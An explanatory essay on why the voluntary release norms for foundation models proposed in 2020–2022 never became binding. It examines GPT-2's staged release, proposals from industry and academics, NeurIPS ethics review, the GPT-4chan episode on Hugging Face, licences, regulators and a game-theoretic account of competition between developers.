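# Why the voluntary release norms for foundation models of 2020–2022 never became binding

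## What did the release norms of 2020–2022 ask of developers?

Release norms are shared expectations about what the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model should do before and when it makes the model available to others. They became a subject of active debate in 2019, when the American company OpenAI declined to publish the full version of one of its language models. Over the next three years, companies, academics and a multistakeholder body proposed norms for who may have the largest models, in what form, and when. All the proposals were voluntary, and none became binding.

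The release norms concerned foundation models, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that did passably on many tasks it had not been trained to do. This adaptability makes release a hard decision, because many products can be built on a single model, all of them inherit its defects, and the developer cannot list in advance the uses that other people will find. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the effects of a particular system with particular users are easier to judge.

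The most consequential thing a developer can release is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and can also train it further on material they choose, which is called fine-tuning. The developer does not see this happen and cannot stop it. An open-weight release, which publishes the weights for anyone to download, is therefore irreversible in practice.

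Developers have several options short of that. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Access through an application programming interface (API) falls towards the middle. Users send requests to the developer's servers and get results back, and the developer can monitor use, limit the number of requests and cut customers off. A developer can also gate a release by giving access only to approved applicants, but this works poorly once the applicants hold the weights, since they can pass them on. Even a short delay before publishing the weights can fail. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

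She places staged release on the same scale, though the term describes timing more than access. A developer that releases a model in stages may still eventually make the weights public, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, the case that made the term familiar.

### GPT-2 as the precedent

In February 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. It published a much smaller version but not the full model's weights, the training data or the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the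 model. It hoped to limit the number of organisations that might do so at first, and to give the field time for discussion.

In May the company named its approach "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each step for people to study the model and discuss its effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company released the 124 million parameter model in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

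During those nine months OpenAI partnered with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The partners got the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. The agreements were the only legally binding part of the exercise, and they governed what the partners could do with the model. OpenAI still decided whether and when to publish.

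The last step, the release of the full model, shows how free that choice was. OpenAI reported at the time that the Middlebury team had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. It also reported that its own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone. On the other side, readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI weighed these findings and published the model. It may well have judged correctly, but its partners had no vote, and the decision would still have been OpenAI's if the findings had been worse.

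OpenAI kept its promises by reporting back after six months and completing the staged release. It continued with the plan even though others had by then released larger models, because it wanted to offer "a test case of a full staged release process". Solaiman and colleagues named a few laboratories that had shown similar caution, including the makers of the news-writing model Grover, but they also named students who had meanwhile rebuilt GPT-2 themselves. Before the first announcement, they wrote, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others decide. They asked for better channels of communication between organisations. OpenAI had already begun to work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

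### Developers' practice in May 2022

Three years later, in May 2022, developers still released their models in different ways. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), surveyed their policies. EleutherAI (a decentralised research collective), Meta, and BigScience (an international project led by the company Hugging Face) embraced broadly open release. OpenAI advocated staged release and gave the general public access only through an API. Microsoft gave API access to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher respectively.

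Solaiman found that language models had tended to become more closed since GPT-2. Those with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end of her scale, while the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, were mostly closed. The greater risks of powerful models could explain this pattern, but so could commercial interest, and outsiders had no good way to tell the two apart. Partnership on AI had warned on its project page that, without coordinated practice, a company might adopt an overly restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when its real purpose was to protect intellectual property.

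Liang and colleagues thought it "problematic" that each developer set its policy alone, because a single organisation could do significant harm to everybody by releasing an unsafe and powerful model, and because all developers would gain from sharing what they had learned about risk. They also saw a collective-action problem, in which developers would all gain if everyone showed restraint, but each had strong economic reasons to move quickly and so underinvested in responsible practice.

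If restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage, advising restraint does not remove that disadvantage. Each developer needs some assurance that the others will hold back too, which a binding rule provides.

### What makes a rule binding

A rule is binding if it states a duty, it names who must fulfill that duty, someone else checks that they do, and they face a penalty if they don't. A contract can meet all four conditions without a statute, and so can the submission rules of a scientific conference, if the conference rejects papers that ignore them.

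A rule could require every developer to let an outside laboratory test a model before publishing its weights, and fine any developer that didn't. Without the outside laboratory, the developer would be testing its own model, and without the fine it could openly skip the test. If the rule addressed only "the community" without naming any developer, each company could assume it was meant for someone else.

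Three texts from these years can be checked against the test. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on 6 May 2021 after two years of meetings, makes six recommendations. The CRFM essay of 17 May 2022, after its survey, proposes a "foundation models review board". Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, issued a joint statement on 2 June 2022. It appeared with a covering text in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*.

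| Text | Operative words | Who bears the duty | Outside check | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, six recommendations | "encourage", "suggest", "recommend" | Researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals | Reviewers, at any conference or journal that adopts the scheme | A venue could withhold a paper; otherwise none |
| Liang and colleagues, review board | The developer "makes a final decision" | Developers that choose to take part | A board, with the developer as a member, advises on each request for access | Publicity, if the developer departs from the advice |
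| Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, joint statement | "We're recommending several key principles" | Providers of large language models in general | None | None |

### Advice without a duty

Partnership on AI's white paper only made recommendations. It encouraged authors "to voluntarily include additional information" in their papers about the purpose of the work, its possible consequences and the computing power it took. It suggested that researchers hold seminars on such consequences, and recommended that their managers review risks early and praise staff who point them out. The white paper was meant as "a basis for further discussion". It included a notice that it should not be read as the view of any specific member of the Partnership, so its publication did not commit member companies to anything.

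The three companies that signed the joint statement of June 2022 presented its principles as recommendations, although the imperative headings ("Prohibit misuse") sound firmer. They hoped that other providers "may learn from and adopt" the principles, which they expected "to change significantly over time". OpenAI called the principles "preliminary" in its covering text. The only thing the signatories said they would do in future was update them. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive quotations for the same page, but none of them undertook to follow the principles. No quotation came from Meta, EleutherAI or BigScience, the developers that favoured open release.

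Only one of the Partnership's six recommendations could have been backed by a sanction. It called for conferences and journals to set up a separate review, by experts from several disciplines, for papers that reviewers had flagged as risky. The experts could ask researchers to redact passages, release the work in stages or share the code only with vetted people. As a last resort, the venue could refuse to publish, which would hurt researchers because their careers depend on publication. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had already begun requiring statements of broader impact in 2020. But each venue would have had to adopt the review voluntarily, and a conference controls only its own proceedings. Partnership on AI observed that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review and reaches the public as preprints, blog posts or open-source code. A company whose paper a conference had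 rejected could still have posted the paper and the model weights online.

### A board that reviewed requests for access

CRFM's board looks most like an institution, but the developer would make the final decision on access. A developer would post a call describing the models on offer. A researcher would respond with a two- or three-page proposal stating what kind of access the work needed and how the researcher would manage the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it.

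If a developer went against the board's recommendation, "this fact would be transparent to the wider community". How much that mattered would depend on the developer, though a company that recruits from universities and wants their goodwill might mind quite a lot. Liang and colleagues also expected that discussion on the board would in some cases change a developer's mind before any disagreement became public. But even the mild sanction of publicity was provisional, because they left the future board to decide whether proposals, reviews and decisions should be public, with a default of openness "absent compelling reasons for confidentiality".

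The scope of the board's reviews matters more than the sanction. The board would have considered researchers' requests to use models that developers still controlled. A developer that had put its weights on the internet would receive no such requests, and one that published only a paper could avoid review by never posting a call. The procedure suited developers between these two extremes, such as Microsoft, whose academic access programme the proposal cited as a template for the call. The board would have opened closed models to more researchers, which was its stated purpose, but it had no procedure for stopping a developer from publishing everything.

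The same paper makes a stronger demand a few paragraphs before it discusses the board. It argues that release should proceed in stages, and that before the general public gets access, some time should pass for analysis and the model should meet "a certain safety standard". This is the closest any of the three texts comes to a rule on publishing weights. But the paper does not say who would write the standard or test a model against it, and the board's workflow has no step for either.

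The three companies did no more to address the release of weights. They had based their principles on experience with APIs and hoped that these would also help developers who chose "open-sourcing". The enforcement measures they listed were rate limits, content filters, application approval and monitoring for unusual activity, most of which depend on the model running on the developer's servers. Once users have the weights on their own machines, a developer can't impose rate limits, and users can remove filters.

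Those measures also all apply to customers. The companies recommended terms of use that forbid spam, fraud and other material harm, and systems to enforce those terms. The GPT-2 agreements had likewise constrained the partner institutions, and Partnership on AI advised researchers on its project page that they could restrict the use of their work by a licence or even "a formal, legally binding, contractual clause". The people who wrote about release in these years thus knew how to create enforceable duties and were willing to do so for those who receive a model, but they proposed none for those who release one.

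### Two questions in place of one

A company that published the weights of a large model in the summer of 2022 did not violate any provision of the three texts, because none of them was meant to be binding. It would therefore be misleading to say that developers broke the norms of 2020–2022.

The groups that proposed these norms asked for little, and they gave some of the reasons themselves. Partnership on AI had met researchers who considered the consequences of their work to be outside their remit, and others who agreed that consequences mattered but disagreed strongly about what to do. It concluded that it had to act without a consensus. Liang and colleagues did not expect a consensus either. They favoured "starting small", and thought the community should settle how to make release decisions before deciding what a good release policy would be. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs pointed out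 that the commercial uses of language models were new and still changing. These are reasonable grounds for a modest beginning, although the companies also had an obvious interest in keeping their own obligations light.

The Partnership and the three companies both described their texts as a first step. Their caution cannot explain why nothing stronger followed, because a conference, an industry body or a government could have adopted any of these drafts, replaced "should" with "must" and attached a penalty.

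## Who could have enforced a release norm?

To turn a draft norm into a rule, someone outside the developer would have had to check the developer's conduct and penalise breaches. An enforcer can do that only if it controls something the developer wants. Several organisations had such control: conferences over publication, cloud companies over processors, and hosting platforms over the sites where people downloaded models. Timing mattered as much as power, because a penalty imposed after a developer has published its weights cannot recall the copies.

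Partnership on AI could draft release rules but had little power to enforce them, although it looked like the natural candidate because its members included large AI companies. If it had made compliance a condition of membership, a company that disliked the condition could have left, and a developer that had never joined would have lost nothing. Enforcement would have required someone with more leverage over developers.

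### Conferences

NeurIPS had this kind of power over researchers and used it in 2020, when it required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. The call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, also allowed the organisers to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a team of ethics experts. The requirement had all the parts of a binding rule, but it obliged authors only to write about consequences, not to change how they released anything.

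Most authors complied, but briefly. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found a mean length of 169 words. About 10% of the papers in effect opted out, which the conference's template permitted when authors thought the question did not apply to them. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. Statements also discussed benefits more than harms, and Ashurst and colleagues suspected that authors had an incentive to play down the harms. Some statements were still thoughtful. The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

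That statement did not affect who could use GPT-3. OpenAI had opened its API to selected users in June 2020, and the conference did not meet until December.

The ethics review had more effect on what authors published. Of the thirteen papers that received a full ethics review in 2020, the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, according to an account quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Some authors had to discuss risks more clearly, and others had to remove problematic datasets.

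In 2021 NeurIPS then softened the requirement by replacing the compulsory section with a checklist, which included a question about potential negative societal impacts. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), written by that year's programme chairs, explained that submitting authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They could answer "no" to some questions, and this was "not a grounds for rejection". Ethics reviewers could comment on a paper, but only the chairs could reject it on ethical grounds, and they reserved this for extreme cases. A year later, one of the chairs, Percy Liang, was the lead author of Stanford's proposal for a review board.

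*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers were accepted subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. The chairs rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds. In some cases the ethics reviewers recommended limits on distributing data or code, so the process could at least address release.

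Conference peer review could not have policed release reliably. As an experiment, the organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers had both copies flagged. If detection depends that much on who reads the paper, a heavier penalty mostly makes the consequences of chance more severe.

In April 2023, however, NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics, which *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) presented as the result of several years' work. That year reviewers flagged 53 main-track papers for failing to comply with it (NeurIPS, 2023). The current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) still requires no separate section on broader impact, but it does contain a release norm: models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards", for example a code of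 conduct that users must accept. NeurIPS can investigate a breach even after the conference. It can revoke a paper's publication, bar the authors from future meetings and inform their employers.

The handbook's provision on "high risk" models comes close to a binding rule on release for people who publish at NeurIPS. It still leaves a good deal to judgement, because the handbook sets no threshold for "high risk". The handbook also asks authors to make weights and code accessible for outside scrutiny, so an author who wants to publish a risky model's weights can find support there.

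A company can also avoid conference review by releasing a model without a paper, which leaves reviewers no submission to reject. EleutherAI did roughly this in June 2021 with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. According to its first-anniversary post, it announced the weights to its members with links to the code, a notebook, a web demonstration and a blog post (EleutherAI, 2021).

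In theory, NeurIPS could have rejected all of a company's other papers as punishment for a release that broke the norm. But the conference depended on the companies too. More than 16% of the papers it accepted in 2020 had at least one author from Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind.

### Suppliers of computing power

A developer needs processors to train a model, so a supplier can set conditions before any weights exist, while a release can still be prevented. EleutherAI is a useful case because its volunteers depended on other people's hardware.

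EleutherAI first used TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, which it got through a Google research programme. One founder still had access from earlier work on GPT-2. The group used them to train GPT-Neo, two models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters published in March 2021, and then GPT-J. Google's chips helped outsiders build and publish open language models while Google kept its own largest ones closed.

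In January 2021, the cloud company CoreWeave promised EleutherAI graphics processors for a model on the scale of GPT-3. EleutherAI paid no money but agreed to thank CoreWeave publicly, to distil the model (train a smaller one to imitate it and be cheaper to run), and to publish the weights for anyone to use. Stella Biderman, who announced the deal to the group's members, wrote that EleutherAI had already planned to do the last two, and that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

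So a supplier, CoreWeave, did set a condition on release by requiring the developer to publish. This made commercial sense, because a company that rents out processors gains when more people have models to run on them. A cloud company could have used the same kind of agreement to require an outside test before publication, but CoreWeave had no reason to want one.

A supplier's refusal to provide computing power would have hindered some developers. In mid-2021 EleutherAI had code that could train a model of 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, but a global shortage of graphics processors was holding the project up. Still, one supplier's refusal would have stopped a release only if the other suppliers had refused too. These included the French state, whose public supercomputer Jean Zay BigScience used to train its model BLOOM. Google and Meta had their own data centres and did not need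 an outside supplier.

### Hosting platforms and the case of GPT-4chan

Many developers publish weights through Hugging Face, whose website lets users store, try and download models. The company can remove a model or restrict who may download it. It used both powers in June 2022, in the clearest attempt of the period to punish someone for irresponsible conduct with a language model.

On 3 June Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about GPT-4chan, a model he had made by fine-tuning GPT-J on posts from a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He had then used bots running the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board, without disclosing that they were bots. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, he put the trained model on Hugging Face, published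 code for running it on a server, and set up a website where anyone could talk to it. He also published test results and documentation with a strong warning against using the model in the real world without strict limits. He did not release the code for the bots.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer asked Kilcher why he had let the bots post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, was concerned instead that anyone could download the model. She pointed to how medical researchers share sensitive data, which is in essence a gated release: applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access.

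Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the company had decided "after a lot of internal debate" to keep the model up, provided that Kilcher's documentation and video warned clearly about its problems and the tool for trying it on the site stayed off. Delangue thought that researchers might learn from the model, though he called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Critics answered that people could still download the weights and automate harassment. By 7 June Hugging Face's engineers had rushed out a gating feature. Fortune (2022) reported that the team in Paris had started work on it as soon as they woke up. Soon after releasing the feature, the company disabled access to the model altogether.

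Hugging Face did what a host can do, but it acted a few days too late. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had copied the files to GitHub and the Internet Archive and posted the links in the discussion on Hugging Face's own site.

Hugging Face also had an earlier chance to act, because Kilcher contacted the company before he released the model, when the gating feature was not ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, wrote afterwards that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to delay. A request at that point might have kept the weights out of circulation, at least for a while. The Gradient pointed out that Kilcher could also have gated the model himself by asking researchers to email him for a copy. He shared the logs of the bots' conversations that way.

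The social sanction came on 21 June, when Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the chief executive of Cohere, the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Such a broad group suggests that researchers who disagreed about openness could still agree on an extreme case.

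The signatories agreed on something narrower than a release norm. They began by acknowledging that the AI community had no shared norms for responsible development and deployment. They accepted that someone could have a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had used the model to post deceptively on a public forum. They did not say that he was wrong to publish the weights, and they did not propose any rule for future releases of similar models.

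Kilcher had asked his critics to name a concrete harm from GPT-4chan that nobody could have caused with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient compared this to publishing a kit for spreading malicious software and pointing out days later that no damage had yet come to light. It argued that a ready-made source of hate speech saves an abuser the work of making one. That seems right, though Kilcher also had a point that GPT-4chan's base model was already freely available. An accepted standard for how much additional risk is too much could have settled the argument, but the field had none.

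The force of censure also depends on how much its target needs his critics' approval. Kilcher had given up an early plan for a paper on the experiment, so no conference could reject it. His video had about 143,000 views, the fifth most on his channel, and his own audience seems to have liked it. Years later his Hugging Face profile was still up and listed him as a member of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected that a letter condemning a single independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Employees of large companies risk little when they condemn an outsider, and signing a similar letter about their own employer would have been harder.

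The pressure did change Hugging Face, which had a working way to gate models by the end of the episode. Developers who wanted to restrict access could now do so easily, and the company could ask for gating the next time a developer contacted it before a release.

### Licences

A licence looks like the strongest tool available because courts can enforce it. Two large open projects of 2022 used licences differently.

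Meta's OPT was a family of language models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. Meta let anyone download the smaller ones but gave the largest only to approved researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta could revoke the licence, which allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited uses including military applications and surveillance.

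Meta limited who received its largest model, but BigScience let anyone download BLOOM, a model of similar size, and use it commercially. BLOOM's Responsible AI Licence forbade certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm others or giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

Both approaches are hard to enforce against a determined abuser. The licensor has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and be willing to sue, possibly in another country. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the licence may work only as a contract, and someone who gets a leaked copy may never have agreed to it. Even so, gating makes unauthorised sharing harder, as Solaiman pointed out.

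A more basic problem is that neither licence bound the developer, whose release decisions a norm was supposed to govern. The developer instead held the right to enforce the licence. Meta chose the conditions for OPT and could have dropped them at any time, and BigScience's terms applied only once it had decided to publish. No user could have invoked either licence to demand that Meta or BigScience test a model before release or withhold it.

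### Governments and broken promises

A government can fine a developer or forbid a release whether or not the developer agrees. But between 2020 and 2022, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force on the release of foundation models. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and negotiations were still under way at the end of 2022.

American regulators did have an older power that can make some voluntary promises enforceable. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) policy statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if three conditions hold:

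- The company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

The commission has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. No statute had required those particular promises, but the companies could not quietly break them once they had made them to consumers. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and violating that order can be very expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

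Suppose a company had told its customers in 2022 that it would never publish a model's weights before a named outside laboratory had tested them, and had then published them untested. The FTC could have compared the promise with the conduct, but it would also have had to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder for a promise about release than for one about privacy. A customer of a writing tool may not care whether the developer also publishes the weights, and the people most at risk from a published model may never have dealt with the company. The company could also have openly withdrawn its promise before publishing, because deception law does not generally oblige a company to keep a policy forever.

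The joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs would have been much harder for a regulator to enforce, because it only recommended what providers should do. To bring a case, the FTC would have had to argue that customers reasonably took the recommendation as a claim about the three companies' own conduct, which would have been hard while the principles were still labelled preliminary. Partnership on AI's white paper would have been even weaker evidence against any company, because it committed no member to anything.

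OpenAI's 2019 promise to report on GPT-2 within six months was a more usable commitment because it named the company and set a date anyone could check.

### After 2022

In 2023 Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, observed that discussions of safe release had "no standards body or default convener". She credited Partnership on AI and Stanford with making space for the discussion. But no organisation was recognised as responsible for bringing developers together and settling on a standard, so a conference or cloud company that wanted to enforce one would have had to write it first. The review board proposed at Stanford might have grown into that role.

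Partnership on AI partly supplied a standard with its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023, expanded in 2024), which is much more specific than the organization's 2021 white paper. The guidance is for companies and groups that provide models, and it separates baseline practices from more demanding recommended ones. The requirements grow with the model's capability and with how widely the provider intends to release it.

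For the most capable models offered through restricted access, the baseline includes tests by outside researchers before deployment, with enough time and computing power to do them properly. Providers should also have a policy on when not to release a model at all. Before research begins, they should write a "pre-systems card" listing the tests they plan to run. This baseline was a substantive change from the white paper.

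The 2024 expansion added guidance for others in the supply chain, including companies that host models. Hugging Face's staff had needed such guidance in June 2022, when they had to improvise a policy on GPT-4chan in a few days. The expansion also included three detailed checklists. One covers open release of general-purpose models, and the other two cover the most advanced, or "frontier", models under restricted access or internal use. None covers frontier models whose weights anyone can download, even though mistakes with those would be hardest to undo.

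The guidance also did not create an enforcer. Providers choose their own outside testers and decide what to do about the findings, and Partnership on AI attached no penalty for ignoring them. The organization acknowledged that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge". Under the guidance, providers should submit their pre-systems cards to regulators "where required", which leaves governments to decide whether to require submission. Partnership on AI said it intended the framework to inform emerging regulation, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

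## Did competition stop developers from binding themselves?

Developers could have bound one another by contract without waiting for an enforcer, but no group of them did so between 2020 and 2022. The usual explanation is competition, since a company that binds itself may fall behind rivals that haven't.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the argument at length, and Liang and colleagues cited the paper when they described a collective-action problem among developers. All three worked at OpenAI, which was still releasing GPT-2 in stages when the paper came out in July 2019.

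### Why companies might race

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products: customers pay more for them, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker in AI because buyers could not easily judge how risky a system was, much of the harm would fall on people who had never bought it, and few rules dealt with AI specifically.

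Competition weakens the incentives further if the first company to market earns the most, because a company that spends time on testing then falls behind. When one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs too. They may all end up in roughly the positions they started from, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race in the same way. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already penalized carelessness.

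They were writing about safety work in general, but their definition of responsible development included a willingness to delay a release until the developer had established that it was safe. A company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of such work and "defects" if it does not. Five conditions make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: it expects to gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
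- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates and the others defect.
- Low advantage: it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- Shared downside: it expects to do badly if everyone defects.

The conditions come from comparing the company's expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. The company should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

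Liang and colleagues treated the collective-action problem as an established fact, but Askell and colleagues called it an open question whether AI development would produce one. They gave no figures for any company's safety spending. They assumed that the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged research that found late movers often do better. They also warned that a single-round model makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies interact repeatedly and can reward or punish each other.

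### A worked example

Suppose two equally placed developers each have a new model and must decide whether to release it now or hold it back for testing. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both release, each gets 1. These numbers are illustrative.

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by releasing instead of 3, and if the rival releases, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

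With these payoffs, a developer gains 1 by releasing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so trust does not solve the problem. Trust would help if the payoff from releasing alone were lower, say 2, perhaps because customers avoided untested models. A developer would then do better to hold back as long as it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. The proposals of 2021 and 2022 could have built some trust by getting developers to share what they had learned, but did very little to change the payoffs.

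A penalty works even without trust. In the original example, a developer always gains exactly 1 more by releasing than by holding back, so any penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice. This assumes that every breach is penalized. If an inspector catches only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects power plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the institute's programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

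So far the two developers have had the same payoffs. In the next case, one is a challenger that has few customers to lose and wants people to notice its model and build on it. The other, the leader, keeps its original payoffs.

| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Challenger's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Only the leader releases | 4 | 0 |
| Only the challenger releases | 0 | 4 |
| Both release | 1 | 3 |
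| Penalty needed to make holding back the better choice | Above 1 | Above 3 |

The challenger gains 3 by releasing, whatever the leader does, so only a penalty above 3 will restrain it. A weaker penalty can leave both developers worse off than no penalty. With a penalty of 2, the leader holds back and gets 0, while the challenger releases and gets 2 after the penalty. With no rule, both release, and the leader gets 1 and the challenger 3. A leader that expected weak enforcement would therefore have good reason to oppose the rule.

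The challenger also has no reason to join an agreement, because it gets 3 when everyone releases and only 1 when everyone holds back, so it faces no collective-action problem. The leader can't win it over by compensating it either. If everyone moved from release to restraint, the leader would gain 2 and the challenger would lose 2, so full compensation would use up the leader's entire gain. These figures leave out the people whom a release might harm, which is one argument for a public rule over a private bargain.

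### Who gained from restriction and who from openness

In 2022, companies that sold API access could profit from keeping weights private, while Meta and Stability AI could gain from publishing them. Developers therefore looked more like the leader and the challenger than like the two equal rivals, as the usual account assumes when it says they would all have preferred restraint.

Among developers of closed models, OpenAI publicly stated a commercial motive. When it launched its API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the models: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and an API let it respond to misuse. Three months later it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, and publishing the weights would have made that licence worth much less.

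The safety reason may also have been sincere. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 sixteen months before it had an API to sell. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that safety work often helped sales. Developers overwhelmingly preferred the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3, and limits on use meant to stop spam also helped customers control their spending. The paper acknowledged that safety and sales could conflict, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, which means forgoing immediate profit. OpenAI promised to invest in safety even then, but did not ask every other developer to adopt its approach.

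A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would have barely restricted companies that sold API access, while holding back their open competitors. If competition were the whole explanation, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs should have wanted such a rule, but their joint statement of June 2022 did not propose one. They may have expected that any rule strict enough to stop open-weight releases would also slow their own launches, not yet seen open models as much of a threat, or worried about the legal limits on agreements between competitors. The companies did not explain the omission, so these reasons are all inferences.

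Among the developers that favoured openness, Stability AI comes closest to being a challenger. It was little known before it published Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It sold image generation through its own service and planned to train private models for paying customers. It raised $101 million that October. The free release surely helped it get investors' attention, though the timing alone does not show how much.

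Meta's commercial reasons for publishing its models are well documented, but only from 2023 onwards. In April 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Meta did not sell a cloud computing service and would benefit if the industry standardised on the tools Meta used. In July 2024 he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue. Meta released the language model Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a requirement that applied to some of Meta's largest rivals and almost no one else.

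This strategy does not explain the releases of 2022. Meta's licence for OPT that year ruled out commercial use, which made it hard for the model to become an industry standard. EleutherAI and BigScience did not sell access to models, and their reasons for openness were mostly not commercial.

### What changed after ChatGPT

The best evidence that one developer's launch changed another's attitude to risk comes from the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told employees that the company had to be more conservative than a small startup because its reputation was at stake. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate"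 the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing the next day.

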